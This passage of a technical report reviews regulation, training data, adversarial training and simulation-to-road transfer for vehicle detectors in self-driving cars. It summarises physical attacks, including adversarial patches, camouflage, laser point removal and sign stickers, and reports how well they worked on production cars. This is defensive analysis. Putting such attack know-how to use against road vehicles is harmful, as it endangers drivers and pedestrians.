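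The draft requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. It also requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects. Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft, although a proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* concerns a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in an annex. That threshold does not limit how long the detector may miss a vehicle.

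Sidley's analysis does not mention sensor attacks, and it mentions manipulation only in connection with the car's data recorder. The summary of the draft in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) does not mention sensor attacks either. A manufacturer could still include patches and laser attacks in its safety case, and an authority could ask for tests of them. But without a common pass mark, two authorities might ask for very different tests.

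### European type approval and the AI Act

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for driverless vehicles. It originally covered only vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on predefined routes between fixed points, and automated valet parking, so it did not cover Level 5 cars. The European Commission has since amended the regulation, and a consolidated version is dated 24 March 2026.

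The 2022 text requires manufacturers to demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable risk, defined as a higher overall level of risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because the definition compares overall risk, a fleet could meet this standard if attacks are rare, even though anyone with the right pattern could make its cars miss a van.

The definition of operational safety includes false and missed detections, disturbances such as fog and sunlight, and foreseeable misuse by other road users. It does not mention deliberate deception, but a deliberately caused failure to detect a van is still a missed detection, so a manufacturer would have trouble arguing that it is irrelevant. Deciding how often to assume attacks will occur is harder, because ordinary accident records contain little evidence of their frequency.

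The regulation's technical annex gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The target applies to the whole driving system, and manufacturers may use other measures. Converting it into a limit on missed frames requires knowing how often attacks occur and how often they lead to fatal crashes.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses adversarial inputs much more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including inputs designed to make a model err. However, Article 2 exempts vehicles under EU type-approval law from most of the act, including Article 15. The Commission must instead take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so Article 15 can affect vehicle detectors only through those rules.

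### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without an approval authority testing them first. In March 2026, Sidley noted that the United States had no comprehensive federal regulation of automated driving systems. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state rules with a clearer federal framework. The new global rules do not automatically change American law, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy them into its own regulations.

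NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) asks manufacturers to consider sensor manipulation risks such as LiDAR spoofing, camera blinding and altered road signs. These examples are closer to the attacks in the research literature than the magnet example in Regulation 155, but the guidance is voluntary.

On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance for automated driving. The proposed topics include safety management, safety cases and verification, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* explains that the agency has also examined how 81 existing federal standards apply to new vehicle designs.

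American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A limit on how many consecutive frames a detector may miss during a defined attack would meet that requirement better than a general demand for robustness. But regulators would have to update the attacks regularly, or manufacturers could train their detectors to pass a fixed test.

China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its stated scope does not include Level 5.

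### Engineering standards

Manufacturers also use technical standards to organise their safety work. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering, from identifying threats to testing countermeasures. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as a detector missing a van in low sunlight. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 describes how to build a safety case for an autonomous product.

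According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 highlight the connection between a model's errors and failures of the whole system. Both standards also stress understanding which inputs matter for safety. This supports a specification based on braking distance, but neither standard gives the number of frames.

| Rule or standard | Legal force | Process it demands | Tests it demands | Numerical threshold |
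|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU and elsewhere | Cybersecurity management | Yes, largely of the manufacturer's choice | None |
| UN Regulation 185 | Pending | Safety management and safety case | Track, road and simulation | No performance threshold in the January draft, according to Sidley |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Safety management and risk demonstration | Yes | Indicative target for deaths per hour |
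| EU AI Act | Indirect for type-approved vehicles | Through future vehicle rules | Through future vehicle rules | None |
| NHTSA cybersecurity guidance | Voluntary | Recommended risk management | Recommended | None |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Threat analysis and risk assessment | Yes, as part of the process | None |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Analysis of design weaknesses | Yes | Developer sets acceptance criteria |
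| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety work throughout the AI system's life | Yes | Developer sets targets |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety case | Evidence, but no fixed road test | None |

A manufacturer can follow these standards and still not test its detector against a patched van. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, so the team that tests the detector in rain and glare may leave out patterns designed to deceive it. The cybersecurity team may leave them out too and concentrate on networks and software, because nobody has broken into the car. The manufacturer should therefore make one team responsible for deliberate sensor deception. It should also put the braking-based limits on missed and phantom vehicles in the safety case, where an authority can check them.

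## Labelled data coverage

A vehicle detector learns from recordings in which people or software have labelled the vehicles. It can meet a limit on missed frames only in the kinds of scene its training has prepared it for. A Level 5 car has to be prepared for every kind of scene, including those arranged by an attacker.

### What a label contains and costs

In a camera image, the label for a vehicle is a class, such as "van", and a rectangle defined by four numbers. In a point cloud, the label is a class and a 3D box defined by seven numbers: three for the centre, three for the size and one for the direction the vehicle faces. The 3D box takes more judgement, because LiDAR records only the near side of a van and the labeller must estimate where the far side is.

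Labelling takes a long time because there are so many boxes to draw. If labellers marked two frames per second in nuScenes's 1,000 twenty-second scenes, with 30 objects in each frame, they would draw 1.2 million boxes. At 30 seconds per box, that would take 10,000 hours.

When someone attacks a sensor, the labels have to describe what was actually on the road. A van keeps its bounding box even if a laser has removed its points, and a phantom vehicle gets no box. A labeller who sees only the attacked data cannot know which vehicles were real, so researchers often add the attack to a recording that already has labels. Testers also need to be careful with evaluation rules that make sense for ordinary data, because a rule that ignores vehicles without any LiDAR points would drop the hidden van from the test.

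A missing label is worse than a misplaced one. If the box around a 4-metre car is 75 centimetres too far forward, a perfect detection has an IoU of only 0.68 with it and fails a threshold of 0.7, though the shift would hardly affect a planner. Most detectors treat unlabelled parts of a training scene as background, so a van without a label trains the detector to report nothing there. If the label is missing from a test scene, a correct detection counts as a false positive and a failure to detect the van isn't counted. Labellers probably overlook distant, half-hidden or strangely painted vehicles most often, and an attacker can make a nearby van resemble one of these.

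Combining datasets may not solve the problem. Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues (2024) reviewed 265 datasets in *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* and called for a standard labelling procedure. They show that six well-known datasets differ in how far from the car their bounding boxes extend and how densely the boxes cover the scene. A distant van may therefore be labelled in one dataset and count as background in another.

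### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, developers adjust the detector's weights θ to reduce its average loss on labelled scenes. In adversarial training, they first alter each scene to make the loss as high as possible, and then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered scene:

minimise over θ: E [ max over d in D of ( L_cls(f_θ(x + d), y) + L_box(f_θ(x + d), b) ) ]

Here x is the sensor data, y the labelled classes, b the labelled boxes, and D the set of changes the attacker can make. L_cls measures classification errors, L_box measures errors in box position and size, and E is the average over the training scenes.

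In this formula, the inner step uses the labels to find the change d that would do the most damage, and the outer step uses them to correct the detector. If a van has no label, the inner step does not look for a change that would hide it, and the outer step may train the detector to ignore it.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) adapted this method from image classifiers, which only assign a class to a whole image. They found that an attack on the class loss also makes the boxes less accurate, and an attack on the box loss makes the classes less accurate, because both outputs use the same features. But the image change that most increases one loss often differs from the change that most increases the other. Their method therefore calculates one change for each loss and trains the detector on the one that gives the higher sum of the two losses. For example,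 if one change produces a class loss of 1.8 and a box loss of 0.6, and the other produces 0.7 and 1.2, the totals are 2.4 and 1.9, so the detector trains on the first.

One very large loss can still outweigh the rest. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) caps each loss so that the training attacks affect all the objects in an image more evenly. This helps prevent an attack from targeting only a large lorry in the foreground and leaving the motorcycle beside it without adversarial training.

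### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning to resist attacks can take far more examples than learning to be accurate. They studied a simple problem with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution:

x ~ N(yμ, σ²I)

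The pattern μ has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The second class has the same pattern with its signs reversed. Every entry has independent noise with standard deviation σ, which is at most a constant times d^(1/4). The attacker can change each entry by up to ε. Under these assumptions, Schmidt and colleagues proved three things:

- One labelled example is enough, with high probability, for an ordinary error rate of at most 1%.
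- A constant times ε²√d examples is enough for an error rate of at most 1% under attack, if ε is at most 1/4 and not so tiny that a single example would do.
- With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every possible learning method has an expected error rate of nearly 50% under attack. This holds when μ is random and the noise is at the top of its range.

A numerical example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of μ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The learner uses one labelled example from class +1 as a template. To classify a new input, it multiplies each entry by the matching template entry, adds the products and chooses class +1 if the sum is positive. For a new input from class +1, the sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

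Now an attacker shifts every entry of the input by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the sum. The template's entries are mostly noise and have an average absolute value of about 4.1, so the attack lowers the sum by roughly 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000 = 10,200. The classifier then gets about half of the inputs wrong. If the learner averages 25 labelled examples, most of the noise in the template cancels out. The same attack then lowers the sum by only about 2,900, and the classifier is almost always right again.

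The number of examples needed grows with √d, where d is the number of values in an image, so larger images need more examples, but not in proportion to their size. A colour image of 300 × 300 pixels has 270,000 values, and one of 1,920 × 1,080 has about 6.2 million. The larger image has 23 times as many values, but its √d is only 4.8 times as large.

The theorem does not show how many labelled vans a detector needs, because it assumes that the data are two clouds of normally distributed noise, that the model outputs one class, and that the attack changes every pixel a little. A detector takes real images and outputs many boxes, and a patch changes a few pixels a lot. Schmidt and colleagues also found a case in which the gap disappears. If every entry of the input is either +1 or −1, the model can round each entry to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1. One example is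 then enough for robust accuracy too. The amount of data a model needs therefore depends on the structure of both the data and the model.

Their experiments with image classifiers fit the theory. On a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 47% of attacked test images, about 50 percentage points below its accuracy on attacked training images.

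### Unlabelled data

A model is robust if its output stays the same when someone alters the input slightly, and checking this does not require knowing the right answer. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used this idea for robust self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label the unlabelled ones, and then trained a new classifier on both sets with simulated attacks.

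In Schmidt and colleagues' model, robust accuracy provably needs only as many labels as ordinary accuracy does. The remaining examples can be unlabelled, and the number needed grows with √d, where d is the input dimension, just as it does when every example is labelled. The number of unlabelled examples proven to be enough is 72 times the equivalent number of labelled ones, but both are upper bounds, so the real ratio may be smaller. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached a similar result.

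On CIFAR-10, training with 500,000 additional unlabelled images gave 62.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method that used only the labelled images. In the house-number experiment, Carmon and colleagues discarded the labels from 531,000 labelled pictures. Using the true labels instead of the classifier's own guesses improved accuracy by at most one percentage point. The attacks during training were essential, because self-training without them produced a classifier that was right on 96.4% of ordinary images and none of the attacked ones.

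Using unlabelled data looks promising for driving because a car fleet records far more footage than anyone could label, but much of that footage may show nothing useful. Carmon and colleagues calculated that if only a share α of the unlabelled data is relevant, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α. If one recording in ten is relevant, a developer needs ten times as many relevant recordings, and therefore a hundred times as many in total.

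Errors in the automatic labels may also harm a detector more than a classifier. A classifier assigns a class to every image, and in this theory the labels only have to be right somewhat more often than chance. When a detector misses a van, it produces no label for it, and the next detector trained on those labels learns that the van is background. If the first detector misses the same kind of van every time, more footage reinforces the mistake.

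### Evidence from detectors

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, showed that class labels, which take less work to produce than boxes, can help. Developers usually train a detector's backbone, the part that extracts features, first on a large set of images that have class labels but no boxes. Li and colleagues used backbones that had already been adversarially trained at this stage, then adversarially trained the whole detector on PASCAL VOC's 16,551 images.

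| Faster R-CNN | Average precision, no attack | Under attack on the class loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.4% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | 58.5% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial training, adversarially trained backbone | 69.7% | 32.2% |

The attack changed each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Even the best version lost more than half of its average precision, and ordinary accuracy also fell substantially. Li and colleagues also retested an earlier defence called AARD, whose designers had reported 41.5% under this kind of attack. When the simulated attack changed pixels in smaller increments up to the same limit, the figure fell to 0.7%. A developer who trains and tests with a weak attack can therefore wrongly conclude that a detector is robust.

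The structure of the network can also reduce the need for attacked training data. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, modified the detector SSD so that small changes to the image could cause only limited changes in most of its internal calculations. A network g has Lipschitz constant K if

‖g(x + d) − g(x)‖ ≤ K × ‖d‖

for every change d. They limited K for nearly every layer, except in the part that calculates box positions. They then trained on about 5,000 KITTI images without simulating any attacks. Ordinary SSD's mAP fell from 79.8% to 32.7% under an attack designed to make objects vanish, while the constrained version's fell only from 76.8% to 75.9%.

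That attack was very weak compared with roadside attacks. Spread evenly over a 1,024 × 1,024 colour image, it would change each value by about a seventh of one brightness step. The constrained detectors lost much more accuracy under larger attacks on PASCAL VOC. The KITTI result supports the idea that a suitable structure can replace some data, but it provides no evidence about printed patches.

The comparisons in both studies keep the labelled images fixed and vary the network or its training. Neither study measures how many more labelled vehicles a robust detector needs, so the square-root law remains a result about a simple model, not a planning rule for driving data.

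### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that a dataset contains. If a developer describes each scene by ten factors, such as rain, light, distance and vehicle type, and divides each factor into five levels, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per scene, a person working without a break would need more than 18 years to label one example of each combination.

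Published measures are much less demanding. Liu and colleagues score a dataset's environmental diversity by adding separate scores for weather, time of day, type of road scene, and number of cities or countries. A dataset with no rainy night scenes still gets credit for both rain and night if it has each separately. If a paper claims diverse conditions but gives no details, its dataset gets a middle score.

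Pairwise coverage requires every level of each factor to appear at least once with every level of every other factor. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so the dataset must contain 1,125 pairs of values. Each scene contains 45 of these at once, so about 50 well-chosen scenes are enough. A smaller case with three factors at two levels shows how this works:

| Scene | Weather | Light | Van |
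|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Plain |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Patterned |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Patterned |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Plain |

These four scenes contain every pair of values, including rain with night, rain with a patterned van, and night with a patterned van, but none shows a patterned van on a rainy night. The larger example has 15,000 combinations of three values, and 50 scenes can contain at most 6,000 of them.

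Testing an adversarial patch without natural image noise can greatly underestimate the loss in detection accuracy. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a patch designed to fool image classifiers reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP on everyday photographs from 36.9% to 33.6%. With natural image noise added, it fell to 20.9%. The comparison does not include noise alone, which may account for much of the second drop, so it does not prove that the patch and the noise reinforce each other.

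Pairwise coverage also leaves out values between the chosen levels, the order of events in a scene, and any factor that nobody listed. It shows whether a situation is in the data but doesn't measure how well the detector handles it. A detector that succeeds once on a rainy night could still have a high failure rate in those conditions. A tester needs about 300 independent scenes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

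A restricted design domain reduces the number of conditions that labelled data must cover. The operator of a taxi service in Phoenix can leave out snow and list the roads its cars drive on. A Level 5 developer cannot restrict the domain this way, and each new factor with five possible values multiplies the number of combinations by five.

A labelled dataset cannot include every pattern an attacker might use. A patch of 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 12,288 values. Even if each value could only be on or off, there would be about 10^3,699 different patches. Most would do nothing, but an attacker can use the gradient of the loss to find changes that help. A gap in the data ordinarily causes an accident only when the missing situation happens to occur, but an attacker can create that situation on the road every day.

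Adversarial training partly avoids the problem because its inner step searches for harmful patterns, so the developer doesn't have to list them. But the search covers only the set D that the developer has chosen. If D contains only patches on the backs of vans, the training includes no camouflage, laser pulses or scratched lenses. The developer therefore still has to list the kinds of attack.

### Automatic labels and data selection

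Software can label recorded data more accurately than the detector in the car, because it can use later frames and does not have to work in real time. When a car approaches a parked van at 50 km/h, the van may be only a few LiDAR points at 80 metres but obvious at 20 metres. The software can draw a bounding box at 20 metres and carry it back through the recording, which labels about 43 earlier frames at 10 frames per second.

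This works poorly against an attack that lasts for the whole approach, because the software may miss the van in every frame. Boxes from a LiDAR detector can label camera images in which a printed pattern hides the van, and boxes from a camera detector can help label LiDAR scans from which a laser has removed points. Neither helps when both detectors miss an object, as with Cao and colleagues' altered traffic cone, so people still need to check a random sample of recordings, including ones in which the software detected nothing.

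With active selection, people label only the frames that seem most useful, commonly those in which the detector has low confidence or two models disagree. A car that records 10 frames per second for eight hours produces 288,000 frames, and selecting one in a thousand leaves 288 to label. Disagreement between a camera detector and a LiDAR detector is especially useful because it exposes many attacks on a single sensor.

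Low confidence is a less reliable signal. Detectors in the ATLAS benchmark assigned high confidence to many of the phantoms they accepted, so a search for uncertain frames would have missed those. Selecting frames from fleet data improves coverage of rare natural scenes, but it cannot find attacks the fleet has never encountered. The developer's own testers have to produce examples of those.

### Augmentation with weather and attacks

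Augmentation adds altered copies of existing recordings to the training data. A developer can add artificial rain to an image and keep the old labels, so the extra examples need no new labelling. LiDAR developers similarly paste cars from other scans into a scene, although this may teach the detector to accept phantom cars as real.

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) measured how weather augmentation affected a camera detector for an autonomous racing car. The detector finds cones, not vehicles. They increased the intensity of seven artificial effects in steps of 2.5% and recorded the level at which the detector's output first became wrong. A score of 100% means it never failed.

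| Condition | Without weather training | With weather training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven conditions | 83.9% | 89.6% |
| Sun flare | 65% | 92.5% |
| Brightness | 86.7% | 100% |
| Snow | 72.4% | 69.7% or less |

The average and the sun-flare figure come from the first augmented model, while the snow figure is the best of the three models. The other two were trained further, one of them on real images of bad weather, but scored slightly lower on average. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that too much extra training can make a detector forget what it had learned.

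The snow result may partly be an artefact. In a separate test of general-purpose detectors, every model's confidence fell sharply at the lowest snow setting and then recovered as the snow increased, which real snow is unlikely to cause. The study used 100 test images and counted only the best-recognised object in each, and the first augmented model also trained on extra pictures of orange cones. The results show that weather augmentation can help in some conditions and hurt in others, so developers should test each condition separately. How much vehicle detection would improve in real rain remains unknown from this study.

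In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) gave each labelled person in the training images a 25% chance of carrying an adversarial patch. They warn that if patches are too common, the detector may learn that a patch is part of the object and report objects where there are only patches. In an autonomous car, training meant to stop patches from hiding vehicles would then make the detector report vehicles that aren't there. A developer can reduce this risk by also placing patches on walls and empty road, where the correct label is no vehicle.

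### Robustness to unseen attacks

Training against one attack helps against similar ones. Lébé and colleagues trained SSD with Zhang and Wang's method and tested it on PASCAL VOC against two attacks used in training and four new ones. They also applied the training to a constrained version of SSD. The table gives mAP under each attack.

| Attack | Used in training | Ordinary SSD | SSD with adversarial training | Constrained SSD with adversarial training |
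|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the class loss | Yes | 0.8% | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| On the box loss | Yes | 1.7% | 33.3% | 31.9% |
| DAG, on object classes | No | 0.0% | 15.1% | 20.3% |
| Creates false objects | No | 0.7% | 32.6% | 36.2% |
| Makes objects vanish | No | 0.9% | 33.1% | 34.7% |
| Changes objects' classes | No | 0.5% | 38.4% | 53.7% |

Adversarial training helped about as much against the new attacks as against the familiar ones. The constrained network did better than the ordinary one on all four new attacks and slightly worse on the two from training, which suggests that some of the ordinary network's robustness was specific to those two. The new attacks differ from the training attacks in their aim, but all six take the same physical form, with small changes spread over the whole image within the same limit.

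Patches are a harder test because the attacker can respond to the defence. Bayer and colleagues trained the YOLOv10 detector against a patch, designed a new patch against the improved detector, and repeated this for five rounds. When each round of training used only the latest patch, the new patches still lowered average precision by 0.10 on average, from about 0.52 with plain grey patches. Patches from later rounds lowered it more on average than those from the first.

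When Bayer and colleagues used three patches per round but left out those from earlier rounds, the detectors again became less resistant to older patches. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training data solved this problem but did not make the detectors immune, and the researchers conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. The experiments used photographs of people with digitally added patches, so the numbers do not apply to vans. A developer should still expect to keep old attacks in the training set and add new ones for as long as the fleet is on the road.

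Robustness carries over least well when the physical form of the attack changes. *SABER* (2025) describes a test on BEVDet, a bird's-eye-view driving detector. The researchers replaced 10% of its training data with images whose pixels they had slightly altered, then fine-tuned it for two passes through the data. The retrained detector's accuracy still fell substantially when they placed in the scene a 3D object shaped to attack the original detector. Two passes is little training, and more might have helped, but the researchers had also not adapted the object to the defence.

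Research outside driving suggests the same. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that training on several kinds of attack made detectors of faked faces more robust to attacks designed on other models. The benefit was limited when the attacks came from a different dataset, and in some cases the training made the detectors more vulnerable.

A developer cannot treat robustness to one kind of attack, such as pixel changes, as evidence of robustness to another, such as patches or lasers. The test data should include at least one family of attacks that is entirely absent from the training data, such as camouflage if the detector was trained on flat patches.

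## Transfer from simulation to the road

Developers can design attacks, train defences and test detectors in a simulator, but the results are useful only if they hold for real sensors. If an attack works only in simulation, the developer spends time on a weakness that the real car does not have. If a defence works only in simulation, the car goes on the road without protection that its developer believes it has. If a simulated test gives the wrong result, the developer may approve an unsafe detector or reject a safe one.

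### Designing an attack for many views

A pattern that fools a model in one image often stops working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this with a method called expectation over transformations, which designs one pattern p for a whole range of views:

maximise over p: E over t in T [ log P(c | t(p)) − w × diff(t(p), q_t) ]

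T is a collection of random changes in conditions such as distance, angle and lighting, and t(p) is the image that the model receives after one of them. P is the probability that the model assigns to a wrong class c chosen by the attacker. The function diff measures how different t(p) looks from q_t, the same view of the unaltered object, and w is the weight given to that difference. E is the average over T. Against a detector, the attacker would replace the first term with the detector's loss, L(f(t(p)), y).

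"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested 3D-printed objects whose textures had been optimised in simulation to fool an image classifier. The simulation included camera noise and the printer's colour errors. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. It labelled the turtle correctly in only 2 photographs and the baseball in 10. The experiment did not test a detector.

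The distribution of views, T, is only the attacker's approximation of the physical world. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that capturing the true range of views would require modeling every physical effect perfectly. If T leaves out headlight glare or the camera's automatic exposure, there is no particular reason to expect the pattern to work under those conditions. A wider T also generally requires a more visible pattern. Because the method averages over views drawn separately, it does not optimize for the long, unbroken runs of missed detections that cause collisions.

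### From the simulator to a printed pattern

Some adversarial patches lose most of their effect when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes a test of two patch attacks on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Digitally added patches lowered the detectors' average confidence to 0.55 and 0.77. With printed patches, confidence was 0.88 and 0.93, and the detectors still found all the objects. Printing and photographing one patch changed more than 99% of its pixel values.

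Some attacks keep much of their effectiveness outside simulation. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers designed vehicle camouflage in CARLA and applied it to a 1:18 scale model car. It succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the type of detector. The researchers attribute the decline from simulation mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and the real ones. They also report that camouflage designed for an SUV still worked on a sports car and a minibus, so an attacker may not always need a new design for each vehicle shape. Zhu and colleagues make a similar claim for their printed patches but give no success rates for comparison.

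A physical test can also use a detector trained specifically for that test. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) presents posters that resemble the road surface and make camera-based 3D detectors report objects that are not there. Such detectors depend on the optical properties of a particular camera, so the researchers first had to train one for their own camera and test site. Their results show that the posters can work outside a simulator, but a production car with a different camera would need its own test.

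A failed attack does not necessarily show that a detector is robust. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) reports that experimenters can deliberately construct conditions in which existing patches fail. A developer could therefore get a favorable result by choosing an angle or distance at which the patch doesn't work, so testers should set the conditions before they see any results.

### Published attacks on production cars

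The best evidence on how laboratory attacks transfer to production cars concerns traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They used two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to design stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car could read both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

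Two of the 30 combinations hid the stop sign every time, both from the same car, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original studies transferred the attacks to unfamiliar models. The researchers had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public. Their versions were about as strong as the originals or stronger against the detectors used to design them, so poor copies probably do not explain the difference.

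| Attack | Transfer success in the original study | Combinations that worked on production cars | Frames hidden from a known detector | Success if the car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The original transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had by far the highest rate but failed on all four cars, while RP2 had the lowest and fooled one.

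The researchers suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the failure. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. A tracker normally drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every distance where the car could detect the sign. The last column of the table gives estimates of how often the attacks would do so, based on outdoor measurements with printed signs.

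Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance to the attacks. The one car without a memory for signs resisted all six combinations tested on it, and the only car that an attack fooled had one. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones may matter just as much.

This kind of memory also makes false signs easier to create, because one brief false detection is enough. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of working in each of five distance ranges, independently. It then has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of hiding a real sign in all five ranges, but a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of creating a false one in at least one range. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, SIB's success rate on unfamiliar detectors was 12.4% for hiding signs and 64.2% for creating them.

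Vehicle detection cannot rely on the same memory, because a van may drive away from where the car last saw it. The evidence on signs is also thin for each combination, since three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

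*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. Both results can be true, since an attack may work on one model and not another. A low average success rate across car models should therefore do little to reassure the manufacturer of a vulnerable model, because its whole fleet may share the same detector.

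### A bound on real-world error

When developers train a detector on simulated scenes, they need to know how its error rate will change on the road. Acuna, Philion and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation*, apply a theorem about domain adaptation, which means using a model on data that differ from its training data. For a simple classifier h with two possible outputs, the theorem gives an upper limit on the error in the real world:

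R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D(P_S, P_T) + λ*

R_T is the average error on real data and R_S is the average error in simulation. D measures how differently the two kinds of input, P_S and P_T, can affect the models under consideration. λ* is the lowest combined error that any one of these models could achieve on both kinds of data. If the error in simulation is 2%, D is 5% and λ* is 1%, the error on the road is at most 8%.

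λ* is large when the simulator and the real data disagree about the right answer. For example, a simulator can label a van that is completely hidden behind a wall, while human labellers would leave it out. No model can then match both sets of labels.

A second theorem warns against training the detector's features to look alike in simulation and reality while the vehicles are in different places. If the labels differ more than the features do, then

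R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½ (√D_y − √D_z)²

where D_y and D_z measure the difference between simulated and real labels and between simulated and real features. With D_y at 0.09 and D_z at 0.01, the two errors add up to at least 2%, however well the developer trains the model. To reduce D_y, Acuna and colleagues placed simulated cars with a simple rule based on how far they are to either side of the automated car, instead of following the lanes on the map. This more than halved the difference from nuScenes, from 0.0014 to 0.00057.

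The upper limit does not cover attacks, because R_T is an average over ordinary driving. If one scene in 100,000 contains a patterned van and the detector misses every such van, R_T rises by only 0.001 percentage points. But an attacker can produce that scene whenever a car passes. A limit on errors under attack would have to use the worst-case loss in both domains and compare attacked scenes in simulation with attacked scenes on the road. The developer would need real examples of attacks, and the simulator would have to support every change a real attacker could make.

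*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports tests of defences on 540 photographs of 30 printed patches, taken at 3, 6 and 9 metres in different light and from different angles. Defences that worked on digital images generally worked on the photographs too. An exception was PAD, which still removed the patches but also mistook people for patches and removed them. As a result, several defences that had looked weaker on digital images did better than PAD on the photographs. A similar error on the road could delete a real pedestrian or vehicle from the image.

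### How realistic simulated sensors are

Developers can measure a simulator's realism by training one detector on simulated data and another on real data, then testing both on real data. *Augmented LiDAR Simulator for Autonomous Driving* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator that places computer models of vehicles in survey laser scans of real streets. *LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents one that takes both the streets and the vehicles from recordings, with a library of more than 25,000 objects. The table gives the average precision for vehicles in real KITTI data at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The two studies used different detectors and tasks, so only figures within the same column are comparable.

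| Training data | Fang and colleagues | Manivasagam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 15.3 | 11.5 |
| CARLA with more detailed vehicle shapes | – | 42.2 |
| The study's own simulator | 30.0 | 73.7 |
| Real KITTI data | 64.8 | 80.0 |

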